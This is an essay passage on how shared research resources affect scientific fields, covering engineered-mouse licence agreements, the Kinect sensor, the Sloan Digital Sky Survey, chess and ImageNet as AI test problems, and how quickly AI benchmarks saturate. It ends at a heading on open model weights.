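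The deposit does better even at the lowest ratio, but that is not enough reason for funders to move most of their money from experiments to collections. A deposit can only add citations to research that somebody has already done. The next material deposited is also likely to be less popular than those already in the collection. The Bloomington fly centre, for instance, has to discard stocks that attract too few orders.

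### Licence terms on engineered mice

The mouse study concerns licence terms more than storage. Most mice used in genetics once carried spontaneous mutations, and the Jackson Laboratory in Maine collected, bred and distributed them. Murray and colleagues call the laboratory the world's largest non-profit repository of research mice, which is hard to reconcile with Leonelli and Ankeny's statement that mouse strains have no centralised stock centre. In the 1980s biologists learned to engineer mice in three main ways. Knock-out mice lack a chosen gene. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. In Cre-lox mice, an enzyme cuts out a gene only in certain tissues, so researchers can study what the gene does in the liver, for example, without removing it from the whole animal.

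All three methods were patented. The University of Utah held the patent on knock-out mice and never enforced it against researchers. The chemical company DuPont controlled the other two patents because it had developed Cre-lox and partly funded the Oncomouse work at Harvard. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), the working-paper version of the mouse study, describe DuPont's licence. Researchers had to report their progress to DuPont every year and accept limits on sharing mice with colleagues, whereas fly researchers shared their flies routinely. Mouse researchers also had to grant DuPont "reach-through" rights to a share of the income from any commercial product they later developed with the mice.

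Few universities signed. Some researchers swapped mice informally against their universities' advice, and in 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory announced that it would supply Oncomice without a licence. Users still risked a lawsuit, particularly if their work was close to a product. Cre-lox mice were harder to get because no public repository distributed them before the agreements, and the scientists who had made them often asked for co-authorship. A laboratory could instead make its own mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

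In July 1998 the NIH, DuPont and the Jackson Laboratory signed an agreement on Cre-lox mice, and a year later they signed a similar one on Oncomice. Academic researchers could then obtain the mice with a one-page form and a small fee, and DuPont gave up its reach-through rights over their work. The terms covered only non-profit institutions. Exelixis later made a similar distinction, giving its fly strains to academics and selling licences to firms. The agreements did not change access to knock-out and spontaneous mice, so these mice could serve as controls for measuring the effect of easier access.

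### What followed the agreements

Murray and colleagues linked 2,171 mice to the articles that first described them, all published between 1987 and 1998, and tracked about 432,000 citations to these articles up to 2006. The mice included 1,895 knock-out mice, 146 spontaneous mutants, 102 Oncomice and 28 Cre-lox mice. The effect sizes here come from the 2009 version of the study. Aghion (2016) repeats the main ones in *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides from after the study's publication.

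Citations to the affected mice rose by 30% compared with the controls. Murray and colleagues left out the year of each agreement and the year after it, since new research takes time to appear. The increase was 22% over the next three years and 43% after that. They also separated citations from people and subjects new to a particular mouse from citations that resembled earlier ones:

| What they counted | New to that mouse | Already linked to it |
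|---|---|---|
| Last authors | +38% | +13%* |
| Institutions | +27% | +13%* |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5%* |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The last author of a biology article is normally the senior scientist. An indexing service assigns the keywords, so authors can't make routine work look original by choosing unusual ones.

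It makes sense that newcomers would respond most, since existing users already had some way to get the mouse. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) shows the pattern for articles published from 1992 to 1994. New keywords became rarer each year for knock-out mice as researchers returned to familiar topics, but after 1999 they became more common for Cre-lox mice and Oncomice.

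Murray and colleagues explain this with a model of academic freedom. Suppose a scientist has a project that is ready for its next stage. With probability α she continues it, and otherwise she works on something she likes better. If someone continues the project, it succeeds with probability p and is then worth Π. Her salary is w. The expected value of this stage is αpΠ − w. If other scientists can get the materials, there is a chance φ that one of them takes up a project she has left, and the value becomes

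[α + (1 − α)φ]pΠ − w

With α = 0.5, p = 0.4, Π = 10 and w = 1, the stage is worth 1 when nobody else has access and 2 when φ is 0.5. Access matters less in a company, because a manager can tell the scientist to continue.

The two agreements also seem to have had different effects. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations in basic-research journals rose by 120% and those in applied journals did not change. After the Oncomouse agreement, citations in applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic ones. This fits the earlier restrictions, under which many scientists could already get Oncomice but were afraid to develop anything commercial with them. The Oncomouse case is therefore closer to a test of licence terms alone. Its overall effect was a 27% rise in citations, compared with 47% for Cre-lox.

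Economists have worried that weaker patent rights would give people less reason to create new materials. The published version by Murray and colleagues found no reduction in the creation of new engineered mice. This is reassuring about the supply of mice, most of which academics can make for their own research, but it is much weaker evidence about the supply of methods for making them. DuPont developed Cre-lox when it could expect to control the method's use, and the 2009 version explicitly leaves aside how to pay for the original discovery.

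### How reliable the estimates are

The agreements were less clearly independent of researchers' demand than the closure of a stock collection. Academics had lobbied for them for years, presumably because they wanted these mice. Murray and colleagues answer that the NIH could have reached a deal at almost any time in the 1990s, so few researchers could have planned around the date. This addresses the timing but doesn't fully rule out the effect of demand. If scientists were becoming more interested in switching off genes in single tissues, citations to Cre-lox mice could have risen faster than those to knock-out mice even without the agreements.

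Murray and colleagues found no significant difference in trend before the agreements, but they concede that their year-by-year estimates are imprecise. With only 28 Cre-lox articles, they could have missed a moderate difference. Their standard errors imply an effect of roughly 17 to 84% for Cre-lox and 13 to 42% for Oncomice, so it is not clear that the Cre-lox agreement had the larger effect.

They also ran a version that allowed a separate trend for the affected mice. In that version, the immediate rise in citations was smaller, at about 15%, and only marginally significant, but citations then grew by an extra 5% a year. The contrast between newcomers and existing users was also much weaker. In Aghion's table, the extra yearly growth is 5.2% for citations by new last authors and 4.6% for citations by old ones. The finding that use increased therefore seems more secure than the finding that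 newcomers accounted for most of the increase.

Citations can also rise without any increase in use. Some laboratories had Oncomice without a licence and may have been reluctant to say so in print. After the agreement, they could publish and cite freely. Citations to Oncomice were already 19% higher in the year of the agreement and the year after, a period that Murray and colleagues had set aside as too early for new research. Papers from laboratories that already had the animals could explain this early rise, but they are a less convincing explanation for an increase that was still growing years later. Citations could also rise without more use at the ATCC if its catalogue reminds users which article to cite.

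Another possibility is that researchers just switched materials. If a laboratory uses a Cre-lox mouse instead of a knock-out mouse, citations rise in one group and fall in the other, so the comparison counts the switch twice. A rough calculation suggests that this didn't distort the mouse estimates much. The 130 affected articles received about 1,700 citations a year, of which the agreements might account for about 400. Even if all 400 had come from the control articles, which received about 41,000, the controls would have lost only about 1% of their citations.

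But the same calculation means the study can't show whether mouse research as a whole grew. A loss of 400 citations would be undetectable among 41,000, so the extra work on Cre-lox mice and Oncomice may have added to the field or replaced other work. Replacement might still be useful if scientists moved to a better mouse for their question, but it would not be growth, and it would make the ATCC's cost per citation look lower than it is. Furman and Stern have put their data in a public archive, so other economists can test some of these alternatives for the ATCC.

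### What the results imply for the start of a field

These two studies are better evidence than anything in the histories of the fly, the worm or yeast that easier access increases the use of a material. They are much less informative about how fields start to grow. A "new" author in the mouse study is new only to one type of engineered mouse, and may have run a mouse laboratory for twenty years. Every material in both studies had already appeared in a published article, usually in a field with money, journals and trained people.

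In terms of the threshold model, the agreements made it easier to enter a field, and certification at the ATCC probably also made more of other groups' work usable. The studies support the model's assumption that groups respond to such changes. They can't show what would happen near the threshold, where the response could be far larger or absent. With the invented numbers used earlier for full sharing, easier entry would start growth in a field of 20 groups but leave a field of 5 stuck. We can't tell from a 30% increase in an established field which of these a young field would resemble.

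The effect may have grown from 22 to 43% because each new user attracted others, but it could equally be because projects are slow and news of a mouse takes time to spread. Murray and colleagues could distinguish these explanations if they knew whether later users had learned about the mouse from earlier newcomers, but citation counts don't record that.

By 1998, before the agreements, scientists had described more than 50 Cre-lox mice and more than 160 Oncomice despite DuPont's terms. Work with either method therefore did not need easy legal access to begin, although informal swapping helped and mouse geneticists already had the Jackson Laboratory.

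A direct test would compare several possible fields at an early stage, some with easy access to a common material and some without. A company can create similar conditions by releasing a cheap device that researchers in many areas find useful, as Microsoft did with its Kinect motion sensor.

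## Two shared instruments: the Kinect sensor and the Sloan sky survey

Laboratories can share an instrument in two main ways. Each can buy its own cheap copy, as happened with Microsoft's Kinect, or they can all use data from one central facility, such as the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which has been observing the sky since 1998. Economists have studied the Kinect using comparison groups, while the evidence on SDSS is mostly counts.

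### From game controller to research instrument

Microsoft launched the Kinect on 4 November 2010 as an add-on for its Xbox 360 games console. Players controlled games by moving their bodies, so the device had to record the scene in three dimensions and track movement.

Researchers in computer vision, who try to make machines see, had been working on the same problem. With ordinary cameras, they had to write software that inferred depth from clues such as the known size of an object. Three-dimensional cameras existed, but *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) reports that they cost $10,000 to $20,000, had low resolution and were easily disrupted by changes in lighting. Each laboratory also had to write much of its own software to clean up the images. The Kinect cost $150 and did a large part of that processing itself, so a novice could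 use its output.

At first the Kinect only worked with an Xbox. On launch day Adafruit, a company that makes electronics kits, offered $1,000 for an open-source driver, the software that would let other machines read the sensor. Microsoft threatened to involve the police, and Adafruit doubled the prize. A week later it went to Héctor Martín, a Spanish computer science student who did not own an Xbox. Within ten days of the driver's release, Microsoft had dropped the idea of legal action. Scientific American quoted a Microsoft director as saying that the company was "perfectly comfortable with hobbyists" using the raw data.

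### Why the surprise matters

The Kinect's launch surprised researchers. If they had known that a cheap sensor was coming, some would have put off projects until they could buy one. Output would then have dipped before the launch and jumped afterwards, and comparing the two periods would have exaggerated the sensor's effect. The surprise also makes it unlikely that growing interest among researchers caused the release. Microsoft wanted to compete with Nintendo and Sony, and it at first tried to stop the use that made the device valuable to science. The mouse agreements are weaker evidence on this point, because academics had lobbied for them.

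However, according to Scientific American, PrimeSense, the company behind the Kinect's sensor, was soon working on another device with the computer maker ASUS. Cheap depth sensing would probably have reached laboratories within a few years even without the Kinect. The Kinect is therefore better evidence about what happens when a tool arrives early than about whether a field needed that particular tool.

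### Output, topics and collaborators

Furman, who also co-wrote the cell-culture study, and Florenta Teodoridis used the same difference-in-differences approach to compare 2007–2010 with 2011–2014. Using IEEE Xplore, a large database of papers in computer science and electrical engineering, they studied 12,549 incumbents, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 newcomers, who first did so afterwards. They matched both groups with researchers who had no motion-sensing papers but had similar earlier records, including number of publications, number of co-authors and variety of work. For the newcomers, they also matched on how closely a researcher was connected, through co-authors, to people in motion sensing.

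To measure changes of subject, they ran a program on the papers' abstracts that groups words which tend to occur together. It sorted the whole literature into about 50 topics a year without relying on keywords that authors choose for themselves. These are the estimated changes relative to the matched researchers:

| Per researcher per year | Incumbents | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
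|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics covered | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| New topics, weighted by distance from earlier ones | +7% | +66% | +22% |
| New co-authors | +5% | +59% | +30% |

The 65% increase amounts to about two additional papers for every three, although Furman and Teodoridis describe it as three for every two. The average newcomer went from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while the matched researchers fell from 1.09 to 1.02. Weighting papers by citations gives similar results, so the extra papers do not seem to have been of lower quality. One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, went on to detect seizures in infants by combining sound with video.

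The newcomers' results have a serious weakness. A researcher only counts as a newcomer after publishing on motion sensing, and people who write more papers have more chances to do that. Suppose the Kinect had no effect, half of all researchers write 2 papers in the four years after the launch and half write 10, and each paper has a 1% chance of being about motion sensing. Someone with 10 papers then has a 9.6% chance of becoming a newcomer, compared with 2% for someone with 2. The newcomers would average 8.6 papers and everyone else 5.8, a difference of almost 50% caused only by how the groups were defined. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers would still give a difference of about 30%.

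These figures are invented, so they do not show how much of the 65% is real. But matching on earlier records would not remove the problem, since the two halves could have had identical records before 2011. The sudden jump after the launch does not rule out this bias either, because the later papers define the group. The same bias would affect topics and co-authors, which tend to increase with the number of papers. I therefore put more weight on the 9% for incumbents, whom the study identified by what they had published before the launch.

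The study also counts first-time authors, which is a closer measure of a field's early growth. Of the researchers who first appeared in the database in 2010, 1,502 had a motion-sensing paper that year. In 2014 the number was 2,985, even though the number of new authors in other areas had fallen by about a fifth. Motion sensing's share of new authors stayed near 1% from 2007 to 2010, then rose every year to 2.5%. This count has no comparison group, so another cause, such as growing interest in robots, could explain some of the rise. It also stops after four years, which is too soon to tell whether the growth lasted.

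Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, uses the same event to study who worked with whom. Before the Kinect, a team that wanted to track movement needed a specialist who could write the software. Teodoridis finds that the fall in cost reduced the need for such specialists and brought in specialists from other areas, who joined through generalists (people whose work spans several areas). A generalist may be better placed to notice that a new sensor suits someone else's problem.

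The Kinect lowered both the price of the equipment and the skill needed to use it. Furman and Teodoridis think the lower skill requirement mattered more, because a computer vision laboratory could already afford an expensive camera. They accept that price may have mattered more to outsiders, who could now try an idea for $150. In the threshold model, both changes lower the barrier to entry, and the Kinect data can't separate their effects.

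The Kinect was cheap, but it performed poorly in bright sunlight. Purdue University's *Repurposing gaming technology for movement science* (2016) describes a comparison between the Kinect and a research-grade system on rhythmic hand movements, which clinicians use to assess coordination problems. The Kinect measured some aspects of the movements accurately but not others. A laboratory that had only a Kinect could have mistaken its errors for a feature of the patients' movements.

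### One telescope and a public archive

Astronomers normally apply for time on a large telescope and get a few nights if a committee approves the proposal. SDSS began with a single 2.5-metre telescope at Apache Point in New Mexico that did nothing but survey the sky. It took images and recorded spectra, which show how much light an object gives off at each wavelength.

A spectrum can reveal what an object is made of and how it is moving. Hydrogen, for example, emits red light at 656.3 nanometres. If that line appears at 721.9 nanometres in a galaxy's spectrum, the expansion of the universe has stretched the light by 10%, and astronomers can estimate the galaxy's distance from that. Measuring the stretch takes a lot of work, because someone has to remove the effects of the atmosphere and the instrument from the raw data and then identify the lines. SDSS does this once, with the same software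 for every object, and publishes the results, so a student can start with a table of galaxies and their distances.

The first public release came in 2001, with a website called SkyServer. *The SDSS SkyServer* describes a database of about 14 million objects and 50,000 spectra. Visitors could click through it or search it in SQL, a standard language for querying databases. An astronomer could ask for every galaxy within a certain distance that is bluer than a certain colour, and get a list that would once have taken many nights of observing. *The World Wide Telescope* reports a trial with typical research questions. Most needed only one SQL statement, and most ran in under a minute. But one 18-line query took a long day to write, partly because the people writing it had misunderstood the data. Outsiders can make only limited use of public data if only the people who collected them know what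 each column means.

The survey's staff seem to have taken this seriously. *The Eighteenth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Surveys* (2023) names good documentation as a main reason so many people use the data, though this is the collaboration's opinion of its own work. The latest release, DR20, came out in July 2026. According to SDSS's *Sloan Digital Sky Survey Launches Data Release 20*, it contains over three million spectra from the survey's current phase, 18 catalogues of derived results, and tutorials that run on the survey's own computers. It also includes the first optical spectra of this phase from a second telescope, in Chile.

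### How many people use it

Singh, Gray and colleagues (2006) found in *SkyServer Traffic Report* that SkyServer had a million visitors from 2001 to 2006, who sent it 16 million SQL queries. There are far fewer than a million astronomers, so most of these visitors must have been pupils, students and curious members of the public. Some of the traffic came from automated programs. Singh and colleagues also found continuing interest in old releases, and they used the log of successful queries to suggest corrections to later users who typed faulty ones.

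Paper counts are a better guide to research. SDSS (2013) found more than 5,000 refereed papers with the survey's name in the title or abstract. It called this an undercount, because some astronomers use the data only to choose targets or calibrate their own images, and don't name the survey in either place. By November 2022, the total was more than 11,000 papers, with over 650,000 citations. If the two counts are comparable, about 600 papers a year appeared between those dates.

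These totals count papers by outsiders together with papers by members of the collaboration, who would have had the data even without public releases. *The Challenges of a Public Data Release* (2016) states that the releases significantly widened the survey's impact beyond its own members, but its evidence is the total at the time, more than 7,000 papers. The totals also don't show how many of these papers astronomers would have written anyway with data from other telescopes. The release schedule could allow a better test. If public access matters, outsiders' papers on a group of objects should increase after the data on those objects are released, relative to members' papers on the same objects.

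### What a facility can share and what it keeps

Telescope time used by one astronomer is unavailable to others. Robots at each of the Sloan survey's two main telescopes now position 500 optical fibres, each of which carries the light of one object to the instrument (Kollmeier, Rix and colleagues, 2025, *Sloan Digital Sky Survey-V*). A fibre that points at a quasar cannot collect light from a star at the same time. Once the spectrum is in the archive, though, a thousand people can study it without leaving less for anyone else. Their remaining competition is mainly over who makes a discovery first, and the fly workers competed over that too.

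Like a telescope, a Kinect can point at only one place at a time, so two laboratories cannot use the same one in different rooms. They don't have to queue, because another costs only $150. Buying another would not work for a large telescope, and an archive would not help someone who wants to know how her own patients move.

The two arrangements also give control to different people. Anyone who buys a Kinect can decide what to point it at, although this freedom depended on Microsoft's decision to tolerate the driver. SDSS outsiders can ask any question they like of the data, but the collaboration decides which objects to observe. *The Nineteenth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2025) explains that even the fibres left over from the main programmes go to projects that members propose. (Remote access to a large language model can fall between the two, because users choose their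 own inputs but the operator decides which internals they can reach.)

Outsiders who use the sky survey's data are also limited by how its objects were chosen. The current survey picks several hundred thousand growing black holes mainly because they emit X-rays. Someone who used that sample to estimate what share of growing black holes emit X-rays would get an answer close to 100%, whatever the true share is. A Kinect user can correct a biased sample by recording more people, but an archive user may have to wait for a later survey or find another telescope.

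Members also get the data earlier. The newest observations in DR20 date from 2 February 2025, almost 18 months before the release, and SDSS notes that the collaboration had already used the data extensively. This delay makes the archive less open but probably helps to fund it. SDSS gets its money from foundations, the National Science Foundation and the participating institutions. In return, the institutions receive early access and a say in the observing plan, benefits that FlyBase cannot offer its contributors.

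Central control makes errors easier to correct. For DR20, the survey's staff reprocessed the optical spectra they had already published from the current phase, so anyone who queries the archive now gets the improved version. Kinect users have to find and correct the errors in their own recordings, much like the laboratories with old copies of the yeast deletion collection.

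## Chess and ImageNet: shared test problems in artificial intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have often shared a problem instead of an organism or an instrument. Everyone attempts the same task and is scored on the result. For several decades the best-known task was chess, and in the 2010s it was recognising objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. Both tasks brought rapid, measurable progress. Chess also shows that a shared system can narrow a field, because the methods that won games taught researchers less about thinking than they had hoped.

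### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

In the mid-1960s Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, used the institute's scarce computer time to run a chess program against one from Stanford University, with the moves sent by telegraph. The Moscow program won 3–1, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. When physicists complained about this, Kronrod reportedly answered that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence.

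The anecdote comes largely from John McCarthy, who led the Stanford side. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) credited the phrase to Kronrod from memory and dated it "probably" to 1966. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he gave the year as 1965. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) traces the comparison's first appearance in print to 1973, in the work of the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Kronrod lost the directorship of his institute over the computer time.

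McCarthy compared chess to the fruit fly to defend research on a game. He imagined somebody telling Morgan in 1910 to work on elephants because they are far more useful than flies. Chess, like the fly, was cheap and convenient to study. Its rules and goal are exact. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, judged it neither trivial nor too hard.

Ensmenger points out that draughts and Go had the same virtues. He thinks chess became the standard test problem because its players had already developed a standard notation, libraries of recorded games and puzzles, numerical ratings, and tournaments with settled rules. Programmers could therefore start with a standardized game, while Morgan's group had needed a decade to produce a standard fly. Chess also had prestige, and many early programmers played it.

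### How deep search took over

Shannon described two ways for a computer to choose a move. It could examine every possible move to a fixed depth, or pick out a few promising moves and follow those further, as people seem to do. He preferred the selective method but gave full details only for the exhaustive one, which relies on a procedure called minimax.

Suppose White can play A or B and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White:

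| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, +1, +4 | 0 |
| B | −2, +5, +6 | −2 |

Minimax assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so White plays A, even though B could lead to better positions. A refinement called alpha–beta pruning gets the same answer with less computation. Once the program has calculated that A is worth 0 and found the reply to B that scores −2, it can skip the other replies to B, because they can't raise B's value.

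A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means scoring about 2.1 million positions. Alpha–beta pruning reduces this to fewer than 3,000 in the ideal case, where the program always tries the strongest move first. The program needs almost no knowledge of chess beyond the scoring rule, and a faster computer makes it stronger without any new idea.

Tournaments favoured exhaustive search, because selective programs sometimes discarded a good move and lost. After the exhaustive program Chess 4.0 won the first of its US computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective method. Ensmenger argues that minimax then crowded out other ways of studying thought, because nothing else won tournaments so reliably. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry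 Kasparov. IBM took the machine apart soon afterwards and never explained its workings to researchers' satisfaction.

In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy compared computer chess to a genetics in which everyone since 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He said that human players, unlike the tournament programs of the time, ignore most moves, reject a move because it resembles one that has already failed, and divide the board into regions that they think about separately. A person could therefore cope with a board 32 squares wide, while a program that searched the whole position could not look far ahead.

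His remedy was to change the contest, for instance by allowing one second per move on identical personal computers, which would have removed the advantage of hardware. The AI researcher David Wilkins had suggested giving programs the rules only at the start of the match, so that nobody could tune a program to one game.

Ensmenger makes a good case that tournaments narrowed computer chess, but he can't show how much AI lost, because there was no comparable group of chess programmers who worked without tournaments. McCarthy himself admitted that dropping selection made the programs play better. Perhaps the selective methods of 1970 were poor, and another twenty years of work on them would have led nowhere.

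Computer chess got a second act a few years after Ensmenger wrote that it "had no such second act". He had contrasted it with the fly, which found a new use in population genetics once the mapping of genes had become routine. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The method came from work on Go, which supports Wilkins's view that Go would encourage machine learning. But McCarthy had also thought that a strong Go program would have to divide the board into regions, and the Go programs that beat the champions had no such step built in.

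### What chess research left behind

Defenders of computer chess reply that it produced methods of lasting use. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, a conference panel published by Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), Wilkins listed techniques that had spread to other areas of AI. One was iterative deepening, in which a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and uses each pass to decide what to examine first in the next. He thought these techniques were a good return from a subject with very little funding.

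On the same panel, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote game programs himself, accepted much of the list but doubted that the results justified the effort. He complained that programmers would spend their time making a move generator 10% faster and neglect long-term questions such as learning. He also expected conventional methods to fall short of the world champion for a long time, but Deep Blue beat the champion six years later.

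According to a later panel, summarised by Nau (1999) in *AI Game-Playing Techniques*, early research on alpha–beta pruning laid a foundation for the general theory of search, which many parts of AI use, but later work on small gains in speed had little application outside games. Several of the most useful results came from other games and had little to do with minimax. For example, methods for storing data in a draughts program were used in DNA sequencing, and a backgammon program that learned from experience inspired work on scheduling lifts. Most of the panellists had built game programs and so had some reason to be generous, which makes their doubts about the later chess work more convincing.

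Chess therefore seems to have helped AI research most in the early years and then less and less, even as the programs' ratings kept rising. A funder who looked only at the ratings would not have noticed that chess was becoming less useful.

Tony Marsland, also on the 1991 panel, concluded instead that twenty years of championships had shown beyond dispute which methods worked. He wanted other areas of AI, such as translation and language understanding, to hold direct contests too.

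### ImageNet and the result of 2012

Machine vision research got a large contest of this kind in 2010. The year before, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) had introduced ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged by the nouns in a dictionary-like database called WordNet. They gathered candidate images from the internet and paid online workers to check that each matched its noun. The collection eventually grew to about 14 million images.

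The yearly challenge used 1,000 of the categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images to train their programs. They submitted guesses for a separate set of images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Because a photograph may show several objects but has only one official label, a program could make five guesses per image. The main score, the top-five error, was the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

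| Year | Entries | Winner's top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 15 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 29 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 81 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 123 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.3% |

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the winner's error rate was more than two-fifths lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning program, now called AlexNet, which was a neural network with about 60 million weights. Most other entrants wrote rules by hand for picking out edges and textures and trained only the last stage, whereas AlexNet learned every stage from the images. Within two years, nearly all the leading entries were networks of the same general type.

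The number of entries to the ImageNet competition, a rough guide to interest, fell by more than half after the first year, partly recovered in 2012, and passed its 2010 level only in 2013, after AlexNet's success. The shared test by itself therefore did not attract a growing number of entries in its first three years. But neural networks had been around for decades and many vision researchers did not take them seriously, so it may still have mattered a great deal that AlexNet won on a test that sceptics already accepted.

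### Donoho's explanation and its rivals

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) argues that the way researchers shared their work explains the speed of recent progress in AI better than any single invention does. He identifies three practices: publishing data, publishing code that others can rerun exactly, and holding open challenges with a score and a public ranking. When all three are easy to use, a researcher can repeat somebody else's result within minutes, change one thing, and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

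He supports the argument by describing what happens when one practice is missing. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, others cannot repeat the work. Without shared code, they cannot build on the winning method, as happened with the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. Without a challenge, nobody has agreed what counts as an improvement. Reproducing work can be difficult even when code is shared. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication exercise in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced.

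In the threshold model, these practices make a field easier to enter and raise the share of other groups' work that a newcomer can use. They plausibly helped, but Donoho makes the much stronger claim that without them the progress of the 2010s could not have happened within a decade.

Faster processors are the obvious alternative explanation for this progress. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games, and its makers wrote that faster cards and larger datasets would improve the results further. The same network would have been impractical on the hardware of ten years earlier. Chess shows how much hardware can advance a field even when sharing is incomplete. McCarthy complained in 1989 that chess programmers were sportsmen or businessmen with little interest in publishing how their programs worked, yet the programs kept getting stronger. Schaeffer (2001),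 in *A Gamut of Games*, credits the progress of game programs to better understanding and new algorithms as well as hardware, so faster processors probably do not explain all the progress even in chess.

Money explains less about the progress in 2012, since most laboratories could afford two gaming cards, but it could explain much of what came later. Donoho acknowledges thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars spent on computing. He adds that other methods would also have improved with the same resources, and that a different kind of program could have produced AlexNet's jump in performance. This is a reasonable argument against giving neural networks all the credit, but it equally supports the view that the money caused the progress.

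Some of Donoho's own examples also suggest that progress doesn't require all three practices. He says challenges repeatedly brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human level in the decades before neural networks took over, yet he lists biometric challenges among those that lacked shared code. In CASP, a long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins, DeepMind won by a wide margin in 2020 but didn't publish the code of its winning program, AlphaFold 2, until the following year. Shared code may be more important for spreading a breakthrough to other groups than for producing one.

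Processors became faster for everyone at the same time, but some machine vision tasks got a large public dataset and a challenge years before others, so comparing tasks would be a better test. If Donoho is right, the number of groups working on a task should have risen soon after its challenge opened, compared with similar tasks that had none. Organisers probably chose tasks that were already becoming popular, so the comparison would also need to cover the years before the challenge, to see whether the number of groups was already rising.

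### Whether everyone was fitting the same test

If many groups use one test for years, their scores may improve without their programs getting better at the task. Luck is one reason. Suppose 100 programs all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently. On a test of 10,000 images, the best of them will typically score about 81%. Its makers may then publish an improvement that doesn't exist, and other groups may copy features that don't make the program any more accurate than the rest.

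Repeated attempts make this worse, so the ImageNet organisers limited each team to two submissions a week. In 2015 they found that a group at the Chinese company Baidu had used many accounts to submit about 200 times in six months, and barred the group from the challenge for a year.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested how much of the published progress was real. They built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran dozens of existing programs on it. Counting only each program's first guess, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from about 57% to 44%, and one of the best newer networks from about 83% to 72%.

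The ranking barely changed, however. The newer networks' lead over AlexNet grew slightly on the new images, from 26 points to 28. They should have lost most of that lead if later researchers had merely tuned their programs to the old images. The general drop was probably due more to the photographs. When Recht and colleagues chose images whose labels more of the online workers agreed on, most or all of the drop disappeared. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that a statistical bias in the matching had made the new images harder, and estimated that this explained all but about 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7.

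This is reassuring about ImageNet's rankings, more so than many people expected, but it doesn't address the problem that McCarthy saw in chess. Deep Blue's strength didn't depend on the particular games it played, and a fresh tournament would have ranked the programs of its day in much the same order. Yet winning at chess turned out to need less of what people call thinking than its promoters had assumed. A new set of ImageNet photographs can be used to test whether programs recognise objects in similar photographs, but not whether sorting photographs into 1,000 categories was the right problem for so many groups to work on.

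### How quickly tests now wear out

ImageNet's organisers ended its challenge after eight years, when little error was left to remove. Tests now last much less time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best program solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

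The two scores are not strictly comparable. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, the corrections could account for at most 42 of the roughly 93 points gained, so most of the rise must have another cause.

FrontierMath also fits Donoho's account poorly. Epoch keeps most of the problems private to keep them out of training data, and OpenAI does not publish Astra's weights or training code. Only the challenge is really open, yet the score rose from near the bottom to near the top in 14 months. Companies like OpenAI build on years of shared methods and software, so this is weak evidence about how the field began. But it does suggest that a few rich organisations can now make rapid progress on a test without sharing much with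 one another.

A test loses its value for comparing good programs as their scores approach 100%. On a test with 43 problems, each is worth 2.3 points, so a program that scores 98% and one that scores 95% differ by a single problem. Biologists' shared systems, by contrast, tend to gain value with use, as phage T4 did when mutants and results accumulated around it. Replacing a test starts a new series of scores that researchers can't compare directly with the old one, so the long, unbroken record that Marsland valued in computer chess is becoming hard to keep.

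## Open model weights as common objects of interpretability research

When a developer publishes a network's weights, many groups can study how the same network works, whereas a shared test such as ImageNet only lets them compare how well different networks perform. Interpretability researchers have studied a short series of standard models this way, starting with one from 2019.

### What a researcher can do with the weights

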